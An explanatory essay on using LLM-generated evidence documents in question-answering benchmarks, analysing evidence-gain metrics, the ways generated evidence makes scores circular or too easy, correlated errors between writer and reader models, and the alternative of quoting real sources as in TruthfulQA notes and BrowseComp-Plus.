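# LLM-generated evidence documents in question-answering benchmarks: whether they can replace human-written evidence, and the risk of circular evaluation

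## What evidence documents are for, and why some benchmarks lack them

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to measure how well language models answer. Some benchmarks also include evidence documents, which are texts that a model receives along with the question and from which it should find or infer the answer. Others have only the questions and answers. To test reasoning from evidence with one of those, researchers have to supply the documents themselves, and a common shortcut is to have a language model write them. Whether this generated evidence can replace text that a person wrote or quoted from a source depends on what the documents are for.

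### The parts of an evidence-based test

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) pairs about 95,000 questions and answers from quiz websites with documents, around six per question. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The reference answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. An accompanying document describes the campaign and mentions that its failure inspired a 1957 novel and a successful film of the same name. The model under test, called the reader model, takes the question and the document and produces an answer.

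The simplest way to mark an answer is exact match, in which a program strips out capitals, articles and punctuation and checks whether the answer is the same string as a reference answer. This can reject correct answers. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, went through 150 answers that exact match had rejected and found that only 62% were wrong. Twenty were right but phrased differently, another twenty were right but missing from the reference list, and seventeen belonged to questions with no definite answer unless one knew the date or the article behind them. Many researchers now use a grader model instead, a language model that compares the reader's answer with the reference.

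The answer need not appear in the document word for word. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many publications an author has. The answer is seven, and the document is the author's web page, which lists the publications without giving the number, so the reader has to count them.

A high score on such a test should mean that the answers came from the documents. A law firm needs to know this before it lets a model answer questions about a contract the model has never seen.

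### Telling the document from the model's memory

Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because the answer may have been in the reader's training data. What a model can state from its training, without a document, is called its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Roberts and colleagues measured it on TriviaQA and two similar datasets by ignoring the documents and training a model called T5 to answer from the question alone, which they compared to a closed-book exam. The smallest T5 got 29.1% of TriviaQA's test questions right and the largest 50.1%, or 60.5% after extra training on names and dates from Wikipedia. Models can also answer questions about fiction without the text. In the closed-book test in *NovelQA* (2024), GPT-4 got 61% of multiple-choice questions about well-known novels right. Guessing could explain part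 of that score, but GPT-4 also got 34% of the free-form questions right.

It is possible to build a reader with very little of this knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. On a test of factual recall called LAMA, a model with three billion parameters scored 3.8% after such training, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. Nearly every reader that people want to test is of the ordinary kind, though, so the usual remedy is to run the same questions twice. Closed-book accuracy is the share that the reader answers correctly without the documents, and open-book accuracy is the share with them. Two quantities follow:

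evidence gain = open-book accuracy − closed-book accuracy

normalised evidence gain = (open-book accuracy − closed-book accuracy) / (1 − closed-book accuracy)

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives an example of why the first run, without documents, matters. Two readers both score 0.60 with the documents, but one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50, so the documents add 0.50 to the first reader's score and only 0.10 to the second's.

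| | Closed-book | Open-book | Evidence gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Reader B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The division is needed because Reader B already gets half the questions right and can gain only the other half. Teachers have long used the same ratio. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* divides a physics class's improvement by the largest improvement possible. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, or 0.34.

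Both quantities are net figures, so a gain of 0.10 may mean that the documents corrected ten answers in a hundred, or that they corrected twenty-five and spoiled fifteen. The normalised version is unstable when closed-book accuracy is high. At 0.95, one extra correct answer in a hundred changes it by 0.2, and at 1 it is undefined. It also assumes that a perfect score is achievable. Xia replaces the 1 in the denominator with the reader's accuracy when given only the relevant passages, and treats the ratio as invalid wherever that accuracy is no better than closed-book.

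A subtler problem arises if experimenters train the open-book reader but not the closed-book one. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) warns that a normalised score can then be positive even when the model has no access to the document. In 7.4% of its comparisons, document input scored higher than the untrained closed-book model but lower than a trained constant input, which contains no information from the document. Part of an apparent gain from evidence can therefore come from training on the task.

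The evidence gain also depends on the document. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small models whose entire training text is public on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. On questions whose answers appeared in the training text, one model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 17% closed-book, 54% when given a 200-word web excerpt containing the answer, and 74% when given the passage that SQuAD supplies with the question. For the same model and questions, the evidence gain was therefore 0.37 with the web excerpt and 0.56 with the SQuAD passage. The paper compares the web excerpt to a textbook and the SQuAD passage to the answer booklet. A human or machine writer who already has the question and the answer is likely to produce something closer to the SQuAD passage.

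A model can still draw on memory when it is given a document. Given the SQuAD passage, the same model scored 74% on questions whose answers had occurred in its training text and 69% on questions whose answers had not. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, so memory may not explain the whole five-point gap.

Outside a test, a model isn't given the right document. It usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and the model uses them to answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. Their retriever turned the question into a vector too and picked the few chunks that matched it best. A second model then read the question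 with those chunks and wrote the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for the much larger closed-book T5. When none of the fetched chunks contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time, partly perhaps from hints in the chunks and partly from parametric knowledge. A wrong answer from a RAG system may be due to the search or to the model that reads the passages. A benchmark with a fixed document for each question removes the search as a source of error, which is one reason people generate such documents when a benchmark lacks them.

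### Why the documents are missing

Some benchmarks have no documents because their makers wanted to test how models answer without help. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misconception, and it tests whether models repeat falsehoods picked up from human text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Giving the model a document with the correct answer would have defeated the purpose of the test, so the benchmark doesn't include passages for the model to read. Each question does come with true and false reference answers and a source that supports the answers, such as a Wikipedia page.

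A lack of evidence documents becomes a problem only when somebody wants to use the questions for another purpose. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has given a wrong answer will correct it after seeing a reference note. They adapted four datasets. Three already had usable text: an encyclopedia paragraph, a supporting passage, or a worked solution by a human. TruthfulQA had only a web address, and for their main tests they built the notes from the linked pages. A link is less useful than a document because the page may be long, it may have changed since 2021, and the answer may be anywhere in it or only implied.

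BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 deliberately obscure questions, lacks documents because it tests whether a system can find its own evidence on the live web. A short answer is enough to check whether the system succeeded. Chen and colleagues, who later assembled a fixed collection of documents for the benchmark, report that the original consists of question-answer pairs without even the addresses of the supporting pages. Without fixed documents, two systems tested a month apart may have different evidence available, and a wrong answer does not show whether a system failed to find the evidence or misread it.

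In other cases the documents exist but nobody is allowed to publish them. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *EnronQA* that companies use RAG largely on their own files, yet most public benchmarks for it draw on Wikipedia or the open web. They instead used emails from the Enron corporation, which US energy regulators had released in 2003 during an investigation. The team cleaned about 100,000 of the emails and had language models write questions about them. Without retrieval, systems scored below 5% on these questions, while they can score above 60% on popular benchmarks. This comparison somewhat overstates the emails' advantage, since the team had thrown out or rewritten questions that either of two models could answer without seeing the email. Still, models' memory would distort an evidence test least if it used private records, which are also the hardest documents to obtain. *The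 Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) lists the substitutes available to developers of business software agents, such as vendors' demonstration systems with little data and no history, and proposes using a wholly fictional company instead. *DRBench* (2025) also uses synthetic emails, slides and spreadsheets for its 100 company-research tasks.

Researchers were adding documents to existing questions before LLMs could generate them. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues found documents with a search engine. They used the question as the query, leaving out the answer to avoid biasing the results, and then dropped pages that did not contain the answer string. When a human annotator tried to answer from the remaining documents, the Wikipedia documents were sufficient for about 80% of the questions and the web pages for about 75%. Generated evidence should therefore not be held to a standard of perfection,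 because genuine documents failed to support the answer a fifth to a quarter of the time.

### Passages that models write for themselves

Researchers first had models write background passages as an aid to answering. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, replaced the retriever in a RAG system with a language model and called the method generate-then-read. In the first step the model gets the instruction "Generate a background document to answer the given question", followed by the question. In the second step it gets its own passage back, with the question again, and answers. In symbols, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is a sum over possible documents *d*:

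p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) · p(d | q)

Nobody can sum over every possible document, so the team approximated the sum with a single document, which they generated by taking the model's most likely next word at each step.

In Yu and colleagues' simplest experiment, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, both wrote the documents and read them, with no search and no training on the task. Exact-match scores rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions, from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA, and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, a third set of everyday queries, even though no new information had entered the system. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a whole document is close to what the model did during training, so it draws out stored knowledge that the question alone does not.

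The generated passages were also easier to use than retrieved ones. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, the retriever found a sentence saying that the ancient Olympic Games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, which leaves the reader to infer the answer. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia, which is the question turned into a statement. On questions where both kinds of passage contained the answer, a separately trained reader model did better with the generated ones. The team also noted that generated passages can be out of date or contain invented facts.

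Generated passages are useful for helping a model answer questions. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) classes systems that answer from them as generation-augmented, alongside retrieval-augmented systems and hybrids that use both kinds of passage, and a user who wants a correct answer has little reason to mind which kind produced it. The same passages are much more problematic as test material. The rise on Natural Questions is an evidence gain of 0.07, or 0.09 normalised, but it came from a document that held nothing beyond what was already in the reader's own parameters. By the formulas above, the reader used evidence, although it had none in the ordinary sense of the word.

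Three questions about a generated document are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is true, which a person can check against independent sources. The second is whether it resembles the evidence that a reader would meet in practice, with the same indirectness, clutter and gaps, which requires comparing it with human-written text for the same questions. The third is whether the reader's score depends on reading it, which can be tested by withholding or altering the document and seeing how the answers change. An accurate passage can still state the answer more plainly than any real source would, a passage that resembles an encyclopedia entry can be wrong, and a passage can be both accurate and realistic even though the reader would have given the same answer without it.

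## How generated evidence can make a score circular

A score based on generated documents can mislead because the test is circular or too easy, and the two faults have different remedies. An evaluation is circular if its material, reference answers or marks come from the same source of knowledge or preferences that it is supposed to test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how well their words match a query. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten, BM25 would get a perfect score, but that score would not show that it searches well.

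Generated evidence can produce a misleading score by five routes:

- The writer model, which composes the documents, sees only the question, so each document repeats what the writer already knew.
- Researchers keep only the documents that turn out to be correct, which leaves mostly questions that the model could already answer.
- The writer gets the reference answer along with the question and states it outright.
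- The writer and the reader hold the same false belief.
- The wording and structure of the documents suit language models better than real sources would.

These often occur together. For example, an experimenter who withholds the answers from the writer will get some false documents and will probably want to filter them out.

### A writer that sees only the question

If the same model writes the evidence documents and answers questions from them, the documents contain only information from its training or fabricated details. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model can get new information from a text.

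Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar arrangement in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked models questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, and had each model write background information supporting its own answer. They then gave the model that background as its only evidence and asked the question again. ChatGPT changed its answer in 4.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 3.9%. Vicuna-33B, the least consistent of the eight models, changed its answer in 16.6%. Although 44.4% of ChatGPT's original answers were wrong, it rarely changed its answer after reading its own documents. The researchers wanted to isolate beliefs that the models held firmly, so they discarded the cases where the answer changed.

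The result seems to conflict with the generate-then-read experiments of Yu and colleagues, in which InstructGPT's scores rose by up to seven points when it read its own passages. The order of the steps probably explains the difference. The models in the PopQA experiment answered first and then wrote a passage to support the answer, whereas InstructGPT wrote the passage first and could recall something while writing that a direct answer would have missed.

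The argument is weaker if the writer and the reader are different models. A large writer may include facts that a small reader could not supply itself, so the document gives the reader new information. But the score then depends on which facts the writer can supply as well as how well the reader uses the document, and a better writer would raise the score without any change in the reader.

### Keeping only the correct documents

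Filtering out false documents can prevent them from misleading a reader that would otherwise have answered correctly. An invented example without filtering gives a baseline for measuring its effect on the score. Suppose the reader can answer 600 of 1,000 questions closed-book. The same model, without access to the reference answers, writes a document for every question. The documents are correct for 620 questions, including 590 that the reader could already answer. If the reader follows every document, it answers 620 questions correctly instead of 600, a gain of two percentage points.

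The experimenter now discards the 380 incorrect documents along with their questions. Closed-book accuracy on the remaining 620 questions is 590/620, or 95%, so evidence can raise the score by at most 5 points. The filter has removed 370 of the 400 questions on which evidence could have helped because the reader didn't know the answers.

| | Questions | Closed-book | Open-book, if the reader follows its documents | Evidence gain | Normalised gain |
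|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer without answers, no filter | 1,000 | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 0.05 |
| Writer without answers, filtered | 620 | 95% | 100% | 5 points | 1.00 |
| Writer with answers | 1,000 | 60% | 98% | 38 points | 0.95 |

Filtering has raised the open-book score from 62% to 100% without changing the model or any document. The normalised gain is misleading here because it reaches its maximum of 1.00 based on just 30 questions, and even on those the model was only reading back its own knowledge. Experimenters can expose the problem by reporting closed-book accuracy before and after filtering (60% and 95% in this example).

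*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in MetaMathQA, a training set of machine-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. MetaMathQA's makers had kept only solutions with the right final answer, and for 51.1% of the problems in the hardest category, the collection contained no new solution. Selecting generated evidence documents this way also removes hard questions, because the model writing the documents fails on them.

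Having the model retry until a document passes the filter would be a poor way to produce factual evidence. Tong and colleagues found that a fairly small model could reach the right final answer on 90% of a set of test problems if it had more than 100 attempts at each. Similarly, a model that guesses a different film producer on every attempt will eventually name the right one, and the filter will accept that document because it checks for the reference answer. The experimenter has then indirectly given the model the answer, and the biographical details in the accepted document may still be invented.

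### A writer that gets the answer

Giving the writer the reference answer from the start makes most of this filtering unnecessary. Ma and colleagues did this in their early work on TruthfulQA, before they turned to notes built from Wikipedia pages. They gave the writer the question and the verified answer and asked for an encyclopedia-style note of 40 to 80 words that supported the answer with a concrete fact, such as a date or a mechanism. The writer had to paraphrase the answer instead of repeating it, and to revise the note once if it failed a check for paraphrasing.

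In the invented example, a writer given the reference answers can produce documents for all 1,000 questions. Closed-book accuracy stays at 60%, and open-book accuracy may reach 98%, allowing for a few flawed documents. The 38-point evidence gain is real, because the reader did not know those 380 answers and took them from the text. The information came from outside the model, through the reference answers. But the reader has shown only that it can copy a stated answer or, at best, recognise a paraphrase of one. The test is too easy, but it is not circular in the strict sense unless the reference answers also came from the model.

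An easy document and a circular test need different fixes. An experimenter can make an easy document harder by spreading the relevant facts over several paragraphs or by leaving the reader to work out the last step. A circular test needs information from a source other than the model, because rewriting the document doesn't change where its information came from.

An easy document may also be what the experimenter wants. Short, plain notes suited Ma and colleagues, who only wanted to see whether a model would correct itself. The same notes would be a poor test of whether the model could find a termination clause in a 90-page contract.

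A language model that is given an answer will usually write support for it whether or not it is true. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write in support of deliberately altered answers, including that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma. ChatGPT wrote that Néma was home to the royal palace and the seat of the French government, and that the government's official website listed it as the capital. When the reference answer is right, the document's main claim will be right too, but the dates and mechanisms around it come from the model's memory and may be as unreliable as the details about Néma.

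### A mistake that writer and reader share

ChatGPT also made mistakes when it wasn't asked to. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, it named Martin Ransohoff instead of Otto Preminger and wrote a fluent passage about Ransohoff's career in film and television. Xie and colleagues used a separate model to check that each passage supported its answer, and this one passed because it did support the answer, even though the answer was false.

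Suppose a reader that shares the writer's mistaken belief gets this passage and answers "Ransohoff". If people supplied the reference answers, the reader loses the mark, even though its answer matches the passage. A reader that would otherwise have answered "Preminger" may also lose the mark if it follows the passage. If the writer supplied the reference answers, "Ransohoff" counts as correct, and a reader that answers "Preminger" loses the mark.

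In the second case the score measures agreement with the writer. If the writer answers 80% of the questions correctly, a reader that answers all of them correctly scores 80%, while a copy of the writer scores 100%. Dietz and colleagues quote the search researcher Soboroff, who warned that if a language model writes the reference data, this sets the model "as a ceiling on performance".

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They took one strong model's answers as the key and marked the other models against it. Models weaker than that one scored above their true accuracy, especially if they were from the same company, because some of their wrong answers matched wrong answers in the key. Stronger models scored below their true accuracy.

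Shared errors are common enough for this to matter. In the same data, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures probably overstate the problem for open questions, because a multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong option, while a free answer can be wrong in many more ways.

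A natural precaution is to take the writer from a different family of models than the reader. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this helps less than one might expect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

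The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. If each model accepts 30% of false claims, both would accept the same 9% by chance. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 14.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations among 15 models, one for pairs within a family and the other for pairs across families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's true-or-false verdicts from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of classifier, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Choosing a more accurate model to write the evidence is therefore likely to be a better precaution than choosing an unrelated one.

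### Wording that suits language models

A document's form can also mislead, even if every fact in it came from outside the model. In the examples in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, generated passages were usually more similar to the question than retrieved ones, and the most similar passages tended to repeat the question's phrasing, as InstructGPT's passage about Zeus did. Search systems cut articles into chunks, so retrieved passages often start or stop in the middle of an argument, while generated passages are complete.

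Much of this would also help a human reader, and to that extent it only makes the test easier. The test becomes circular if the model reading the evidence does better because the text resembles what it would have written itself. The models in that study usually favoured their own passages over those of other models, which suggests this may happen. A single open-book score cannot separate the two effects. Starting from a genuine source does not help if a model then rewrites it, because the rewriting may bring back the convenient phrasing and the complete, orderly structure.

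### Whether comparisons between readers survive

The best argument for still using generated documents is that all readers get the same text. If the documents are too easy, they are too easy for every reader, and the better reader should still score higher. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) defends its machine-written reference answers in the same way, arguing that systematic errors in them "affect all models equally" and so do not change the rankings.

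The argument holds under a condition that is easy to write down. Let T be the score that a reader would get with human-written evidence, and b the amount that generated evidence adds to it. For two readers A and B, the difference between their observed scores is

(T_A − T_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The second bracket has to be zero for the difference between A and B to be right, and small compared with the first for their order to be right. It is most likely to be small if A and B use the same language model and differ in something else. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this with machine-written questions and answers about real documents. Their synthetic tests agreed fairly well with human-made ones on which search settings worked best, but not consistently on which language model was best.

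The value of b depends partly on which questions the reader can answer without evidence. In the invented example, suppose a second reader can also answer 600 of the 1,000 questions closed-book, but its knowledge is unrelated to the writer's. The two readers have equal closed-book accuracy on the full set, but on the 620 questions that survive the filter, the first reader, which is the same model as the writer, answers 590 (95%) and the second about 372 (60%). Evidence gain is biased the other way, because the second reader can gain up to 40 points and the first only 5. Real models share much of their knowledge, so the distortion would normally be smaller.

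Even on a benchmark written by people, models can differ widely in how much they answer from memory. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions without any tools, and web search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points from search. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 therefore scored higher overall, 73.0% to 69.8%, although search helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro much more. On new questions about events of the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools, and the earlier rankings no longer reliably predicted the results. Evidence documents written from a model's memory would add to this distortion, since they mostly cover what models already know.

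The defence also fails if one of the models reading the evidence also wrote it, or is closely related to the model that did. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a bias strong enough that each model ranked itself first on the test it had made. The ERI benchmark may have the same problem. GPT-5 Mini generated it, and GPT-5, from the same company, scored highest with 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. GPT-5 may have been the best of the seven models tested, but the benchmark alone can't settle that. The ERI paper also argues that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of the three strongest models would have departed from it and received a low score. That argument would be stronger if strong models made independent mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that their mistakes overlap more than those of weaker models.

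Treating all systems equally doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best systems from a 2024 competition for search systems and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a language model that grades how relevant a passage is to a query. By human judgment, this improved the systems. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve of them got more than 0.95 out of 1, while human judges gave those twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. After the re-sorting, Umbrela's scores and the human scores differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, up from about 8%. Part of the increase may have come from the systems being closer together, so that small differences decided their order. Documents that state the answer create the same difficulty, because if every reader scores about 98%, the order depends on a handful of questions.

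The size of these distortions can rarely be estimated without human-written evidence to compare against. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks with an entirely machine-written collection of texts, acknowledges that search models' preference for such text may affect its rankings "by an unknown amount". Many people also use a benchmark for the score itself rather than to compare models. A law firm that wants to know whether a model makes few enough mistakes to read its contracts needs an accurate score, and testing every model on the same easy documents does not provide one.

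## Finding and quoting real documents instead

Before generating any evidence, a benchmark builder can look for real text that already supports each answer. A language model can help by finding a page and copying the relevant sentences, so the facts and wording come from whoever wrote the page. Copying also makes errors easier to catch, because a program can check whether a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, while someone has to research a generated sentence to find out whether it is true.

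Ma and colleagues switched from generating evidence to quoting real documents partway through their work on TruthfulQA, so the two methods are easy to compare. Chen and colleagues collected whole web pages for BrowseComp, and their records show how many questions can be lost this way.

### Two prompts for TruthfulQA

The two prompts that Ma and colleagues used for their reference notes differ in almost every rule:

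| | Early prompt (generated notes) | Later prompt (quoted notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers supplied | One verified answer | All verified answers and all misleading ones |
| Source of facts | The model's memory | Wikipedia pages found by web search |
| Length | 40–80 words | 35–90 words |
| Wording | Encyclopedia style, with the answer paraphrased | Wikipedia sentences copied exactly, if one to three in a row are enough |
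| Details | At least one number, date, mechanism or name | No number, date or cause unless a quotation supports it |
| Citations | None, and no phrases such as "according to" | At least one per sentence, with the exact quotation and the page address |
| Missing support | Leave out uncertain details | Return "insufficient" and no note |

The early prompt allowed only verifiable facts, but it also required a concrete detail and gave the model no way to decline. Together, these rules make the model likely to invent details when it has little information about a question.

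The later prompt produces notes that are much easier to check. For example, every number in a note must also appear in one of its quotations, which a program can test. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the answer, because a genuine quotation can mislead. The prompt covers one such case. If the page linked from TruthfulQA describes a fictional object, the model must find another page on the general subject instead of presenting the object's powers as real.

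The model still influences quoted evidence because it chooses the sentences. It has access to both the right answers and the wrong ones, some of which later appear as the reader model's multiple-choice options, and it must list the wrong answers that its note rules out. Its notes may therefore fit the test better than a passage chosen by someone who had seen only the question. The later prompt also has no rule against stating the answer, so a quoted note can make the question as easy as a generated one does.

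When no short run of Wikipedia sentences is enough, the model may write its own sentences to connect several quoted facts. Ma and colleagues say that the later prompt minimises the model's stylistic influence, but this is more convincing for the copied notes than for those with connecting sentences. They don't report how many notes are of each kind or how often the model returned "insufficient". They used 604 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and a lack of support may explain some of the 213 omissions.

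### Which results rest on which notes

Ma and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores only from tests with quoted notes. Two other parts of the study still use generated notes.

One is the training data. The team fine-tuned models on pairs of better and worse replies, and some pairs taught a model to correct itself when it saw evidence. For TruthfulQA, the evidence in those pairs was generated notes. After this training, the share of wrong TruthfulQA answers that the models corrected when tested with quoted notes rose for all four models, by between 2.4 and 16.2 percentage points. This suggests that generated notes can be useful for training even if they are doubtful as test material, but the evidence is thin. The test set had only 120 TruthfulQA questions, and a single question could move the result by more than a point.

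The other is the analysis of what happens inside the models. Ma and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in giving in to a user's pressure overlapped heavily with those most involved in accepting evidence. On TruthfulQA, this result depends on generated notes. But the overlap among the top 50 neurons was also between 38% and 86% on the other three datasets, which had human-written evidence, so the main finding doesn't depend on the generated text. They ran their experiments in steering the models' behaviour only on TruthfulQA, so those results do depend on it.

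### How often quoted notes corrected an answer

The quoted notes helped the models correct few mistakes. The table gives the percentage of initially wrong answers that each model corrected after seeing a reference note, before any extra training. EX-FEVER contains claims to mark true or false, and AQuA contains mathematical word problems.

| Reader model | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
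| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 67.6 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.1 | 62.1 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4 | 61.6 | 86.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3 | 59.2 | 81.2 | 67.3 |

The table contains no generated notes, so it can't show whether real passages are much harder to use than generated ones. Quotation alone can't explain the low figures for TruthfulQA, because PopQA's notes are also Wikipedia text and they corrected at least about 60% of wrong answers.

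The datasets differ in other ways that probably matter more. PopQA's passages often state the answer directly. For example, one question asks what Magdeburg is the capital of, and the note begins with the fact that Magdeburg is the capital of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. On EX-FEVER, a wrong model only has to switch to the other option. Three of the four models also abandoned more than 90% of their correct EX-FEVER answers when a user merely suggested the opposite, so part of their high correction rate may come from switching easily. AQuA's notes are worked solutions that lead to the answer. TruthfulQA's questions, by contrast, target misconceptions, which a model may be slower to give up.

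Ma and colleagues did not report a direct comparison of generated and quoted notes. Such a test would give the same models the same questions with each kind of note and compare how many wrong answers each kind corrected. Until someone runs it, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from how the notes were made.

One of the quoted notes shows how a real passage can be harder to use than a generated one. The question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile, and the answer is Nauru. According to the note, Nauru is the third-smallest country, at 8.1 square miles, and Monaco, the second smallest after Vatican City, is 0.80 square miles. The reader has to notice that Monaco is below the limit, infer that Vatican City must be too, and conclude that the third-smallest country is the answer. A model given the answer could have written that no smaller country reaches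 one square mile.

This makes the quoted note a better test of reasoning from evidence, but the result is harder to interpret. A model that still answers "Monaco" after reading the passage may have not used the evidence or failed to infer what it implies.

### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp's questions combine several obscure clues, so a short quotation is rarely enough to support an answer. One question asks for the title of a publication on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations that appeared before June 2023. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Confirming it requires the publication and a page about each of those two authors.

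To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. The model returned a table that listed each clue, the address of a page that supported it, and the relevant content from that page. The team downloaded the pages and passed them to human annotators. They lost questions at every step:

| Step | Questions lost | Questions left |
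|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | | 1,266 |
| o3 returns usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| Every cited page downloads | 137 | 1,005 |
| Annotators confirm the evidence | 175 | 830 |

The first step failed when o3 declined to answer because of low confidence or returned a badly formatted table. In the second step, some pages could not be downloaded, and others did not exist because o3 had made up their addresses. A program can detect a made-up address by trying to open it, whereas a generated document can look sound even when it contains a made-up fact.

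The annotators then had to mark the text that justified each clue and decide whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. Both checks are necessary because a passage that contains the answer may leave other parts of the question unsupported (*CMASS*, 2026). If the evidence fell short, the annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The team also excluded 42 questions that depended on distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous or multiple answers.

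The final benchmark has 830 questions, about 66% of the original set, and 100,195 documents. Each question has 6.1 supporting documents on average, of which 2.9 contain the answer, at least implicitly. Most of the other documents in the collection are distractors, which the team collected by splitting the questions into simpler searches and saving the results.

The supporting documents are sufficient to answer the questions. When GPT-4.1 received all of them for each question, it scored 93.49%, and annotators confirmed that the questions it missed were also answerable. Chen and colleagues later reported that the same model scored only 3.86% closed-book. The documents, which people had written for other purposes, therefore gave an evidence gain of 0.90, or 0.93 normalised. A test can use real documents without becoming impractically hard, at least when the model doesn't have to find them.

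Real documents don't prevent a model from answering from memory either. GPT-5 scored 26.18% closed-book and o3 scored 19.52%, while the other models scored below 8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

The pages are also much longer than the notes for TruthfulQA. Documents in the collection average about 5,200 words, and the labels apply to whole documents, so they identify a supporting page but not the passage to quote. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) therefore had to locate the exact passages with a matching program and, in difficult cases, a language model.

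### Lost questions and selection

The third of the questions that were lost probably weren't a random sample, which makes the loss more serious. A question drops out if any of its pages fails to download, so questions that need many pages are more likely to drop out. If one page in fifty fails, a question with two pages has a 4% chance of dropping out, and a question with six pages has an 11% chance. The remaining questions would need fewer pages on average than the original set.

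The search model also affects which questions stay in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their documents may lean towards pages that o3 finds easily, although annotators replaced many of them. This matters because o3 is also one of the models they tested, and other OpenAI models may search in similar ways. The selection is milder than filtering generated documents, because o3 had the answer and only needed to find support for it, so the benchmark can still include questions that o3 would fail.

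Annotators could have recovered some of the lost questions, but the 261 that dropped out in the first two steps never reached them. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours on the other 1,005, or about 24 minutes per question. At that rate, the 261 would have taken about 100 more hours, and probably longer, because the annotators would have started with incomplete evidence or none. This workload may explain why such benchmarks are rare. In August 2026, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* described BrowseComp-Plus as the only public benchmark of its kind with relevance labels for each question's documents.

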